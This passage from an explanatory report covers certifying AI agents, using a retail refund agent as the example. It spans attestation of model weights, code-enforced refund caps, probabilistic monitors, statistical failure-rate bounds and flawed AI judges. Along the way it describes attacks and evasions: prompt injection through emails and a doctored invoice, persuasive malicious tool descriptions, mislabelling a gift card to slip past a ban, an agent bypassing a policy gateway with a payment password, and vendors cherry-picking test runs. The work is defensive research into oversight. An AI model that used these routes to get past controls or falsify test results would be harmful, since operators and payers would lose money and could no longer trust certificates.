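| Remote attestation | The machine that replied had loaded these files | 2.2 times the same processor work without a TEE (Schnabl and colleagues) | The chip maker, and whoever can reach the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | These weights give this output | 41 to 50 times the time for the reply (Solberg) | The proof system and its software |
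| Replay | A batch of replies fits the named model and settings | One more pass of the model over each sampled reply (Karvonen and colleagues) | An auditor with the weights and seeds |
| Test of the text | The API shows no clear sign of substitution | Under $0.16 in API charges, plus a few minutes on a GPU (*API-TAIL*) | The reference copy, and that the provider cannot spot the audit |

### Attesting a test score

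A certificate's failure rate is of little use if the vendor tested one model and deployed another. Schnabl and colleagues use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to tie a score to the weights behind it. The model provider and the auditor each encrypt their material and load it into the same TEE, so the provider never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The TEE runs the test and signs a report containing the score and the hashes of the weights, test code and test data. The report goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second TEE starts only if the weights match the hash in that report, and it attaches the score to each reply.

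Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attested record that the compressed model was made from the full one. In the prototype, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. Even with an attested record, the two versions can fail at different rates, so a behavioral certificate should cover only the version that the auditor tested.

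The prototype's reports cover only the model. For the refund agent, the auditor would also have to load the prompt, tools and settings into the TEE and include their hashes in the report. The auditor should also state how many times the test ran, because a vendor could run it ten times and publish only the best score, with a genuine signed report for that run.

A cryptographic proof could tie a score to the weights without trusted hardware. At Sable's price, proving 3,000 test conversations of one 4,096-token request each would cost about $192, far less than proving a year of live traffic.

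### What the issuer can sign

With the shop's present setup, the issuer can at most attest the shop's own server and repeat the provider's statement about which model it used. To say more about a particular conversation, the issuer needs the provider to run the model on confidential GPUs and publish a hash of the weights, which would replace the version name in the manifest. The shop's server and the provider's machine would also each have to sign their part of the conversation.

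If the agent refunded $150 on a gift card in that conversation, all of these reports would still be valid. They would help the shop show that the certified configuration made the mistake and that nobody had swapped the model. The issuer could then sign this sentence:

> According to reports signed with keys that the chip makers vouch for, the machines that produced the refund agent's replies at 14:02 on 3 March had loaded the weights, serving software, prompt, tool code and settings listed in the manifest. This assumes that nobody had broken the hardware's protection.

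## Certifying limits that are enforced outside the model

An attested refund agent can still pay out on a gift card, but it cannot refund more than $200 if the payment company's software rejects larger refunds. The strongest claims in a behavioral certificate are about limits like this, because ordinary software responds the same way to the same request and an assessor can read its code.

The model can act only through tool calls, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises operators to treat it as untrusted and control the calls. Instructions in the system prompt are a weaker control because of prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in text the agent reads, such as an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that no product can fully remove this risk and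 recommends safeguards that restrict the system's actions without relying on a language model.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a customer writes that a $250 coat arrived torn, and the agent decides to refund the full price.

1. The model proposes a call to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet.
2. A policy check outside the agent intercepts the call and compares it with the rules.
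3. If the rules allow the call, the tool runs. Here they don't, so the check returns a refusal, and the agent can pass the case to a human.
4. The software logs the call and the decision.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle steps as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Before the tool runs, the monitor works out what state the call would lead to, such as a new daily refund total. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old state.

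AWS sells a check of this kind. Its gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. Operators can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language without loops. This simplicity lets other software translate the rules into formulas and prove facts about every possible request. That software can, for example, find a rule that never permits anything or show that a new version of the rules permits more than the old one. In one of AWS's examples, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then narrows the refusal to orders of more than 200. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. An issuer could compare the old and new versions whenever the operator edits the rules.

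Such a proof covers the rules in the code, which may differ from the rules people intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* implements an example limit of "$500 or less" as `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. That error is harmless, but a rule that allowed more than the stated limit would make a certificate false. The issuer should read the coded rule and test amounts on both sides of the limit.

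The check also needs trustworthy data. AWS distinguishes facts from a verified login, which the model cannot alter, from values that the model writes into the call. If the model fills in the product type, it can get past a ban on gift card refunds by labelling a gift card as shoes. The refund amount doesn't have this weakness as long as the tool pays the same amount that the check reads.

### The refund agent's two caps

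The payment company hosts the refund tool and enforces two limits there:

- It refuses any refund above $200.
- It refuses any refund that would take the agent's total for the preceding 24 hours above $20,000.

The first cap does not limit how many refunds the agent makes. The shop handles about 2,740 conversations a day, so an attack that worked in all of them could cost $548,000 a day. The second cap limits this to $20,000, a figure an insurer can use. The shop normally refunds about $12,000 a day, so the cap leaves room for busy days. Once the agent reaches the cap, it has to pass further refunds to a human, so an attacker could delay other customers' refunds by using up the allowance.

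A daily total is harder to enforce than a single amount because the software has to track earlier refunds. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can keep running totals over up to 24 hours, but only within a session. The caller chooses the session's ID. If the shop opened a new session for each conversation, the $20,000 limit would apply to each conversation separately and do little to limit the day's total. The shop could use one ID all day, but any update to these rules ends the session, and the total restarts from zero in the next one.

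The payment company therefore counts refunds in its own ledger. It reserves each amount before paying, since otherwise, if the total were $19,900, two $100 requests arriving together could both go through and exceed the $20,000 limit. The limit covers a rolling 24-hour period because, with a limit per calendar day, an attacker could take $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after.

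The payment company sees the order number and the amount but not what the customer bought, so it cannot enforce the ban on gift card refunds. The shop could check product codes in its own software before forwarding a call, and it should, because each rule enforced in code leaves fewer failures to estimate by testing. In this example the shop does not check them, so the ban depends on the model following its prompt.

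### Behavior certificates in A2AS

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "behavior certificate" for each agent, a file that declares which tools, files and commands the agent may use. For example, a certificate might allow an agent to read certain files but not write any, or to run only approved commands. The developer can supply the certificate, or an organization can inspect the agent and sign its own. Software loads the certificate with the agent and checks the agent's actions against it at runtime. The certificate contains no estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes.

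The behavior certificate is the only one of the five controls in A2AS that acts in the program's code. The other four act on the text the model reads.

| Control | What the software does | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior certificates | Checks tool calls and file access against the declared permissions | The code that performs the check |
| Authenticated prompts | Attaches a hash to each input and can reject altered ones | The code, but an unaltered input may still be malicious |
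| Security boundaries | Puts tags around text from users and tools | The model treating tagged text with suspicion |
| In-context defenses | Adds instructions to distrust outside text | The model's compliance |
| Codified policies | Adds the operator's own rules to the prompt | The model's compliance |

The name "codified policies" could mislead a relying party. In one of the examples, the policy is a line in the prompt telling an email assistant not to send or modify emails. An assistant with a tool for sending emails could still send them. A behavior certificate that withheld the tool would prevent this, so an issuer can describe withholding the tool as an enforced limit, but not the prompt instruction.

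Neelou and colleagues list five limitations:

- The controls in the prompt use extra tokens.
- Models may misinterpret the defenses and policies, or comply only partly.
- Small models may lack the reasoning ability to apply them.
- A misconfigured certificate or a poorly written policy can create a false sense of security.
- The rules are designed for text, so attacks through other media, such as images, may get past them.

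They consider these operational factors, not flaws in the framework. They also say that in-context defenses significantly reduce the success rate of attacks, but report no measurements of their own and leave benchmarking to later work.

Even a working permission check may not stop the harm. In one use case, an attacker hides instructions in an invoice so that an assistant replaces the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The behavior certificate makes the assistant read-only, so it can't schedule the payment. But its extracted data could still contain the false number, and an employee who relied on that data would pay the attacker.

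The security company Wallarm, which helped develop A2AS, uses these certificates mainly for monitoring. According to Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, its product drafts a certificate from the agent's observed behavior, and a person reviews and signs it. The product then reports departures from the certificate within seconds, and in some setups proposes a new blocking rule. If the agent has been using a tool it doesn't need, the draft certificate may include that tool. A payment could also go through before anyone read the report, so an issuer should state whether the software blocks a forbidden call or only reports it.

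### Actions that carry a proof

Sometimes the party enforcing a rule cannot see the data the rule depends on, as with the payment company and gift cards. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof that its action satisfies an agreed rule. The operator writes the rule in formal logic, and a compiler turns it into equations. The agent, or a program working for it, then proves that it has data satisfying the equations. The receiving system can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work, and it rejects the action if the check fails.

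In Gabbay's translation, zero means true and any positive number means false. The statement a = b becomes (a − b)², which is zero only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, since a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a refund R must equal the price paid P, and the reason code c must be 1 (returned) or 2 (damaged). The action satisfies the rule if

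(R − P)² + (c − 1)² × (c − 2)² = 0

A $150 refund on a $150 item with reason code 2 gives 0 and passes. The same refund fails if the item cost $120, which gives 900, or if the reason code is 3, which gives 4.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the payment company could check that the rule was followed without seeing the shop's order records. But the proof shows only that some data satisfies the equations. A dishonest shop could invent that data, so the rule must also tie it to a source the payment company trusts, such as a delivery record signed by the courier.

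Gabbay compares the idea to proof-carrying code, a technique from 1997 in which a supplier ships a program with a proof that it meets the customer's safety policy. Here a proof accompanies each action, so nobody has to inspect the agent. The proposal is at an early stage, and Gabbay leaves measuring the proofs' overhead and checking that the compiler translates rules correctly to future work. Gabbay also stresses that a proof cannot show that the rule was the right one. If the rule's author forgot to exclude gift cards, a gift card refund would arrive with a valid proof. Where the payment company can read the records itself, an ordinary check is simpler.

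### Rules that rely on fallible detectors

Some rules depend on a judgment that software can get wrong, such as whether a photo shows a damaged item. If the detector making that judgment is wrong, a policy check that works perfectly can still allow a bad refund. Testing a detector on labelled examples can establish an upper bound on its error rate, but an agent may use several detectors in one task, and their errors may be correlated.

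Suppose the shop accepts a damage claim only if one detector approves the photo and another approves the written complaint. The first wrongly accepts 2% of false claims and the second 5%. If the errors are independent, both accept a false claim 0.1% of the time (0.02 × 0.05). But if the second wrongly accepts every false claim that the first does, the rate is 2%. Among 10,000 false claims, that means 200 bad refunds, compared with 10 if the errors are independent.

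Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the worst case without assuming independence. In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second file and sends the result to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. With independent events, the first file leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that at least one file leaks is

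0.09 + 0.20 − (0.09 × 0.20) = 0.272

In the worst case, every failure of the tool happens when the first file is sensitive, which raises the probability of that leak from 0.09 to 0.10. The two leaks also never happen together, so the total risk is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one, but would allow it if it calculated the risk under independence.

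An exact calculation must consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The faster method tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. It therefore allows some combinations that could not occur, which can make the answer too high but never too low.

The researchers tested the method on recorded agent tasks, including 197 sequences of shell commands. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. The table shows the share of unsafe actions each method blocked on the shell tasks.

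| Method | 20% threshold | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier method that also allows for correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| A separate yes-or-no cutoff for each detector | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

On these tasks, the new method never blocked an action unnecessarily, whereas 2% to 3% of Praline's blocks were unnecessary. It took 221 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,015 for Praline. But on a set of larger problems from another field, it was about six times slower than Praline.

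The perfect scores show that the fast method agreed with the exact calculation, not that it stopped every real leak. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random, modified the shell tasks by adding a step that sends data out, and excluded tasks too large for the exact calculation. On long tasks that combine many files, the bound can rise to 100% even if each risk is tiny, and the monitor would then block everything.

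The method also assumes that attackers cannot change how often a detector fails. That is a strong assumption for a shop, because a customer who learns which edited photos pass can send one every time. An issuer who uses such a bound should state this assumption next to it.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose writing such assumptions into a contract for each safety check. If the assumption holds, the check's guarantee holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee becomes the next check's assumption. They argue that an agent needs at least three checks, because the information they need becomes available at different times. In their example of a care-home robot, one check compares the robot's plan with instructions and policy, a second examines whether current conditions allow the plan,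 and a third controls the robot's movements. For the refund agent, a photo detector's error rate might apply only if the photo shows the item in the order, so an earlier check would have to guarantee that.

The robot's three checks are assumed to succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so they fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. In the worst case, the failures never overlap and 23% of runs fail, so the system is safe at least 77% of the time, whether or not the checks are independent. If the second check's success probability drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 62%, and improving the other two to 0.99 raises it only to 73%.

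The paper also gives a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the chances of two checks failing together. An issuer should not use it, because in the paper's own example it comes to 0.830, which is higher than the exact probability of 0.826.

The probabilities in the example are illustrative, and Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a certification target, not deployable certificates. If the operator replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to re-estimate the probabilities from new runs. The $200 cap needs no new estimate because the payment software enforces it regardless of the model.

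### What the caps leave open

Code can enforce a rule only if the rule's terms correspond to data the software has. The 30-day limit needs a delivery date, which the courier can supply. But the policy also requires a returned item to be unused, and somebody has to inspect the item to check that.

The check must also cover every route to the action. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service evaluates every action that passes through its gateway. But an agent that can run its own code and obtains the payment password could bypass the gateway and contact the payment service directly. The payment company's caps are stronger because they apply inside the service that pays the refunds. Even so, they would not cover store credit or discount codes if the shop later let the agent issue them. They also would not stop a human from approving the $250 coat refund after the agent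 passed the case on, so the certificate should cover only refunds that the agent makes itself.

Because the manifest cannot show whether the payment software applies the $200 limit, the issuer should test the service directly with a refund of $200.01, with several simultaneous requests near the daily total, and with requests from a new session.

None of this prevents harm within the limits. The agent might confuse two customers with the same surname and refund $150 to the wrong one. The payment software would approve the refund and log it as allowed, because the amount is below $200 and the day's total is below $20,000. If one conversation in 1,000 ended in a forbidden refund, the agent would make about three a day, at a total daily cost of at most about $600, and neither cap would normally stop them.

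## Bounding a failure rate by testing

To find out how often the refund agent pays a forbidden refund within its caps, the issuer has to run it on a sample of conversations, count the failures and calculate how high the true rate could still be. This upper limit, called a failure-rate bound, describes the agent's overall record, whereas conformal methods, covered in the next section, concern individual outputs.

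### The steps of a test

The issuer should complete the first four steps before seeing any results, because a choice made afterwards can favor the agent.

1. Define the failure event, including borderline cases. For the refund policy, one such case is a parcel that the customer posted on day 30 and the courier delivered on day 33.
2. Choose the unit that counts as one trial, such as a tool call, a conversation or a whole task.
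3. Describe the operating distribution. Here it is all conversations that customers started between July and September.
4. Fix the number of trials and the highest bound that counts as a pass.
5. Draw the conversations at random, each independently of the others.
6. Run the certified configuration on each one and decide whether it ended in a failure.
7. Compute the bound, and publish it with the number of failures and trials.

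A failure rate depends on the unit used to count it. If one conversation in ten ends in a refund, a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations is also 1 in 100 refunds. A payment company that reads "0.1%" as a rate per refund would underestimate the risk tenfold.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 harmful results among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur also warns that a tester who sends 100 messages in an attack, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

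Running the agent on old conversations is awkward because a recorded customer can't answer a question the original agent never asked. The issuer can have another model play the customer, but then the bound applies only to simulated customers. Or the agent can handle real conversations while a person checks each refund before it is paid.

Each certificate needs a fresh test sample. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) calls the use of fixed test sets for certification a fallacy, because once a set matters commercially, nobody can rule out that some of it has leaked into the training data.

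### Zero failures and the rule of three

Let p be the agent's true failure rate. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, u, is the rate at which a clean test would have only a small probability α, where α is 5% for 95% confidence:

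(1 − u)^n = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 3,000 clean conversations, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, or just under 0.1%.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln α. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is about −ln(α) ÷ n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

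An agent that passes all of 500 test conversations therefore has a bound of about 0.6%, which would allow 6,000 forbidden refunds a year. With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound falls to 0.1%, which still allows 1,000. The actual number may be far lower, since the test found no failures. It may also be slightly above 1,000 in a particular year even if the certificate is correct, because at a true rate of exactly 0.1%, chance alone would usually put the year's count between about 940 and 1,060.

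The 95% describes the testing procedure. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.1% or higher has at most a 5% chance of completing 2,995 conversations without a failure. An issuer who tested 100 agents that each failed in 0.1% of conversations would therefore expect to certify about five of them. The probability that a particular agent's rate is below 0.1% also depends on how good such agents usually are, so it need not be 95%.

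Smaller tests are much easier to pass by luck. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used safety benchmark AdvBench.

### Allowing for some failures

If the tester finds failures, the same idea applies with a longer formula. *Available Guardrails* (2026) defines the bound as the rate u at which a test of n cases would produce k failures or fewer with probability α:

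Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i) = α

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one above. A spreadsheet can solve it with the inverse beta distribution, as BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) for 95% confidence. For the refund agent it gives:

| Failures found | Bound with 3,000 conversations | Failures a year this allows | Conversations needed for a bound of 0.1% |
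|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 2,100 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 | about 7,750 |

Three failures in 3,000 tests is an observed rate of 0.1%, but the upper bound is 0.26% because an agent with a much higher true failure rate could also have failed only three times by chance.

The smallest possible test is often a poor choice for the vendor too. An agent that fails once in 2,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 clean conversations. If the issuer instead plans 7,750 conversations and allows three failures, that agent has a 46% chance. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations passes the larger test 99% of the time and the smaller one 74%. An agent that fails at the permitted rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing either test. *Available Guardrails*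 recommends doing this kind of calculation before testing, so that nobody pays for a test that a good agent would probably fail.

Rules in code can make the test smaller. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proofs that cover part of a program's inputs. If a share w of the inputs remains unproved and the program fails on a share p of those, the overall failure rate is w × p. Suppose the shop's software disabled the refund tool for every customer without a recent delivery, and only 20% of conversations came from customers with a recent delivery. To keep the overall rate below 0.1%, the issuer would need a bound of 0.5% on that 20%, which takes 598 clean conversations. The issuer would also need good evidence for the 20% figure.

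### Who decides which rate is acceptable

Even with a bound of 0.1%, someone must decide whether 1,000 forbidden refunds a year are acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that this is a public decision and that engineers should not make it alone. In their proposal, an authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and the developer then tests the system against them. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Because the authority publishes the failure limit in advance, anyone can repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate.

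For the refund agent, the payment company could set the limit in its contract, which would also keep the vendor from choosing a limit after seeing how the agent performed.

Levy and Perl take their example from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion flight hours. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples would certify a probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. The inequality says that, for n independent results between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With no failures and a margin of 10⁻⁹, the calculation is

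n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

The zero-failure formula needs ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹. That is 500 million times fewer, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that a rare failure varies little from sample to sample. Even for the refund agent's 0.1% at 95% confidence, it would require about 1.5 million clean conversations where Clopper-Pearson requires 2,995. Levy and Perl themselves call Hoeffding's bounds notoriously conservative. But 4.6 billion trials is also out of reach for most systems, and the shop would need 4,600 years to handle that many conversations. (A later section deals with failures this rare.)

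The testing method RoMA tries to use fewer samples by making an extra assumption about the distribution of a model's confidence scores. It makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold, even if no such failure was observed. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

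Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the test for normality when the changes are random single-character typos, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In a comparison with exact counts, RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% when the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. These errors are small for many purposes, but the larger one, 0.17 percentage points, exceeds the refund agent's whole limit of 0.1%. When normality fails, Levy and Perl suggest restricting the certificate to changes for which it holds, or checking every possible input in a small range. Their worked example, an automatic braking system, describes the procedure but includes no test results. Clopper-Pearson does not assume normality, so an issuer can use it on any agent whose failures someone can count.

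### LLMCert-T: certified bounds on tool selection

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies Clopper-Pearson bounds to agents that pick tools from a large pool. Anyone can publish a tool in an open registry, so an agent may come across tools with misleading descriptions. In LLMCert-T, the paper's testing framework, a search program shortlists 10 tools from a pool of 300, and a language model then chooses one after reading their names and descriptions.

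Each trial starts with a random user request. Another language model then adds five new tools to the pool, and the agent chooses from it. In each later round, that model uses the agent's previous choice to replace its five tools with more tempting ones. The trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses acceptably in all ten rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each setting, in five batches of 200, and computed bounds at 95% confidence.

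Without the added tools, the four models they tested chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time, and the lower bounds on their success rates were 69% to 75%. With the added tools, the upper bounds for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, were:

| What the generator adds | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Persuasive tools that don't do the job | 20% |
| Near-copies that crowd the right tool off the shortlist | 20% |
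| Tools that demand administrator rights | 65% |
| Tools whose descriptions provoke a refusal | 73% |
| Tools for a related but different task | 75% |

In one case, the user wanted to book a meeting room, and in 9 of 10 rounds the agent chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which had an impressive description but no booking function. Five existing defenses helped only a little against the two most damaging kinds of tool. The best raised the bounds to 30% and 45%.

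These bounds are upper limits on the agent's success rate, so they certify a weakness. A relying party usually wants an upper limit on the failure rate instead. For the persuasive tools, about 180 of the 1,000 trials succeeded, so the same data would support an upper limit of about 84% on the failure rate. The 75% in the last row is also an upper limit on success, and does not mean that the agent succeeds at least 75% of the time.

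The two sets of figures also define a trial differently, as one choice without the added tools and ten in a row with them. Ten in a row would be harder even if the tools were harmless. The bound after a single round with persuasive tools is a fairer comparison, and at 50% it is still a large drop. The figures also don't apply to an ordinary registry, because the generator kept adapting to the agent. When the generator made the same number of attempts without seeing the agent's choices, the bound was 37%. The four models are also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

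Yeon and colleagues publish the generator's prompts, its settings and the list of phrases it may add, so another tester can reproduce the distribution behind each number. An issuer who tested the refund agent with simulated customers would have to publish the same kind of detail.

### Errors by an AI judge

Testers have to decide whether each trial failed. When that takes judgment, as with a photo of a damaged item, many use a language model to decide.

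Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the judge's errors change the count. If the judge flags a share d of true failures and a share f of acceptable results, then the flagged share is

f + (d − f) × p

where p is the true failure rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of forbidden refunds and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. If the agent fails in 0.1% of conversations, the judge flags about 1.09% of them. That is about 33 out of 3,000, and 30 of those are false alarms.

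Feng and colleagues correct for this with a small set of human-labelled results. The tester runs the judge on that set to estimate d and f, then uses them to convert the permitted failure rate into a permitted flag rate. This flag rate is then lowered to allow for chance in the large judged sample and for uncertainty about d and f. In simulations with a permitted failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged results, the method could beat human labels alone if the judge was good enough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of data differently to estimate the failure rate itself.

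For rare failures, this correction can require more human labels than testing without a judge. With 100,000 judged conversations and 5,000 human labels, the refund agent would pass only if the judge flagged less than about 0.85% of its conversations. But the judge flags 1% of acceptable conversations, so even a perfect agent would usually fail the test. Raising the threshold to 1% would take about 54,000 human labels, while 2,995 would be enough without a judge.

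A person checking the refund agent for forbidden refunds has to read only the conversations that end in a refund. If one in ten does, that is about 300 of the 3,000.

Without such a shortcut, people can review everything the judge flags and separately test how many failures it misses. If the judge catches all of 36 known failures, the tester can be 97.5% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures like those. If the judge then screens about 4,100 conversations and people confirm no failures among those it flags, the tester can be 95% confident overall that the true failure rate is at most 0.1%. This works only if the 36 known failures resemble the ones the agent actually makes.

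Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. For the model with the most repetitive errors, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

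A judge built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap. The experiment did not test judges, but it is a good reason to choose a different model for judging. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns of a similar problem with learned evaluators, which can introduce dependencies that make a system look certified while it still violates its constraints.

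Yeon and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with people's on 200 results, and the two agreed on 186. Correcting for results the judge wrongly accepted as successes lowered the two 20% bounds to 18% and 15%. Errors of that size hardly affect a finding that an agent usually fails, but they would invalidate a claim that an agent fails only 0.1% of the time.

### Related test cases

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that each trial is independent. Test writers often produce many variations of a few situations, and an agent that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect,

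1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Suppose the issuer writes 300 refund situations and words each in ten ways. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at roughly 0.19%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only 300, and the bound is 1%. ρ was nearly that high, about 0.9, in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions produced from each rule. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions.

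Kaur cautions that the design effect is only an approximation here and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial. The simplest remedy is to avoid groups by drawing conversations at random from the shop's records, with at most one per customer. Running the same 300 conversations ten times shows how much the agent varies on those 300 but, like rewording them, reveals little about the rest.

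### Repeated attempts until a pass

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 conversations without a failure. If the vendor can repeat the test with new conversations and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. The issuer can prevent this by registering each test before it starts and publishing every result for that configuration.

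Stopping a test early causes a similar error. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons of game-playing agents in which the true difference was zero. A tester who checked an ordinary interval after every hand and stopped at the first favorable result would have claimed a difference in 61% of these comparisons, typically after about 59 hands.

Extending a test after a failure weakens the guarantee if the issuer uses ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45 clean runs, or 77 if one fails. It recommends adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. Suppose the refund agent's issuer plans 2,995 conversations but extends the test to 4,740 after one failure, 6,290 after a second and 7,750 after a third. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would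 then pass about 11% of the time, compared with 5% if the test always stopped at 2,995 and allowed no failures.

An issuer who wants to decide when to stop testing as results come in can use an anytime-valid bound, which holds whenever the tester stops. Bhardwaj and colleagues build such a certificate from a method that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the failure rate is below the limit. The odds are set so that, if the rate is at or above the limit, the money doesn't grow on average. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so a tester who reaches 20 can stop and certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

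For the refund agent, one reasonable bet compares the 0.1% limit with a failure rate of 0.02%. Each clean conversation multiplies the tester's money by 0.9998 ÷ 0.999, a gain of about 0.08%, and each failure divides it by five. The money reaches 20 after about 3,740 clean conversations, plus about 2,010 more for each failure. With no failures, this test takes 25% more conversations than the fixed test, but the tester can look at the results as often as they like. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the false certification rate was at most 4.71% for every permitted bet size.

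### Choosing the best of many prompts

Developers usually try several prompts and keep the one that does best, which has much the same effect as repeating the test. If 20 prompts each had a true failure rate of 0.1% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) addresses this problem for guardrails, which are filters that block malicious requests. The software writes 20 prompts using training data, then tests them all on separate certification data. It applies the Bonferroni correction, which allows each prompt only a twentieth of the total permitted error. Among the prompts that pass, it chooses the one that lets the most legitimate requests through.

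A second procedure writes new prompts in response to earlier certification results. Reusing the certification data this way would normally make it unreliable, because the prompts could gradually adapt to it. The software therefore reveals only a rounded result or whether a check succeeded, and it limits the number of checks. In 12 settings for detecting planted instructions, the fixed list produced a certified prompt in 8, and the adaptive search produced one in all 12. On fresh test data, no certified prompt missed more attacks than its limit allowed.

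Those limits were 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks, at 90% confidence, so the experiments don't show that the method works at 0.1%. The certificates also don't cover attackers who keep trying versions of an attack until one gets through.

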